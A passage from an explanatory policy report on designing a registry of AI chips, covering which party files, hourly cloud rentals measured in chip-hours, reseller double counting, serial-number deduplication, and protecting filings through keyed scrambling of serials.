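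But a finance company may have no technical staff and no idea what the chips are doing. A group can also easily set up several of them. If it holds 120,000 chips through six finance companies with 20,000 each, and the law tests each company separately, none of them has to file. Counting together all the companies under a common parent would fix this, but it requires deciding who the parent is. Unrelated investors who own 20,000 chips each would still be missing from the registry.

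The operator is the better choice for the main filing, largely because splitting legal title among several companies doesn't change who runs the machines. The owner's records are more useful as a check on that filing. If the finance company leased out 120,000 chips for the site and the operator reports 110,000, an inspector knows to ask about the other 10,000.

### Capacity that changes hands every hour

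If the cloud provider rents out the 120,000 chips by the hour in blocks of 10,000, up to 12 customers can use them at once, and a single day can include 288 rentals. The operator and the finance company don't change, so either could file one entry that stays accurate for the whole quarter.

Neither entry would show who did the computing. A test based on who uses the chips would be meant to show this, but most customers would never hold enough chips to have to file. A customer that rented all 12 blocks would be above the threshold only during the rental, and a snapshot on the last day of the quarter would probably miss it.

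The registry could measure a customer's total use instead:

Chip-hours = the sum of chips × hours over all of the customer's rentals

A customer that rents 120,000 chips for 100 hours uses 12 million chip-hours, and so does one that rents 10,000 chips for 1,200 hours. At half the chips' maximum 16-bit speed, each customer could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. A test based on the largest number of chips rented at one time would cover only the first customer, although both could train a model of the same size.

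Only the cloud provider sees all of these rentals, so it is best placed to keep the customer records, even if someone else files the entry for the cluster. A January 2026 BIS rule already includes a similar requirement. Applicants for certain chip licenses must list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

If a cloud company rents 10,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them to a developer, both suppliers can truthfully report that they provided 10,000 chips. Adding the two reports counts the same chips twice, as can happen with gas companies that sell to each other. The reseller may also be the only supplier that knows the developer's name. The November rule addresses this by covering "indirect" access, but a data center can't identify the developer if the reseller won't name its customers.

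### Serial numbers and company identifiers

An entry with separate fields for the landlord, chip owner, operator, cloud provider, large users and ultimate parents would avoid having to choose one owner. It would also invite double counting, because anyone who added up the entries by owner and by operator would include most chips twice. Serial numbers solve this. If A is the set of chips on one company's list and B the set on another's:

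Distinct chips = chips in A + chips in B − chips in both

Suppose an operator lists 100,000 chips and a finance company lists 60,000, with 40,000 serial numbers on both lists. The lists add up to 160,000, but there are 120,000 chips.

Registries can use company identifiers, such as the 20-character legal entity identifier that many financial regulators use, to establish that two differently spelled names belong to one company. Links to parent companies also allow totals for a whole group. But company identifiers can't show whether two entries of 60,000 chips describe the same machines, so a registry that wants totals by group and by place needs facility identifiers as well.

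A simpler remedy is to count each chip toward only one total. The AI Diffusion Rule set separate limits on computing power for countries and for approved companies. BIS explained that once a company had its own limit in a country, its chips no longer counted toward the country's limit. This prevents double counting without serial numbers, but the country's total then omits those companies' chips.

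A registry of serial numbers has to be updated as chips fail. If 3 percent of a cluster's 120,000 chips fail each year and the operator adds their replacements without deleting the old numbers, the registry will list 3,600 more broken chips every year. Someone who wanted to hide chips could also copy numbers from broken ones, so inspectors would have to check a sample of the list against the machines.

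A large operator probably has an inventory system that can export 120,000 serial numbers in minutes. Keeping the six roles in each entry up to date would take more work. The layered record of Stargate Abilene needs at least ten entries, so there would be at least 60 names to confirm per filing, or 240 a year if filing is quarterly. Recording the landlord and the parent companies once for the whole site would considerably reduce the number of confirmations.

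Losing secrecy may harm companies more than the paperwork does. If exposed, a full record would show competitors which developers rent from which cloud providers and how much they rent, and would show thieves where each chip is. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2024 proposal, bars the government from disclosing such filings unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. This prevents routine publication but would not stop someone from breaking in and stealing the records.

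The registry could reduce the damage from a breach by storing scrambled versions of the serial numbers, which still match when two companies list the same chip. The companies would have to scramble them with a secret key, because serial numbers follow patterns and an intruder could otherwise scramble every likely number and look for matches. The registry would have to keep the key apart from the data, and inspectors would need access to it whenever they checked a machine.
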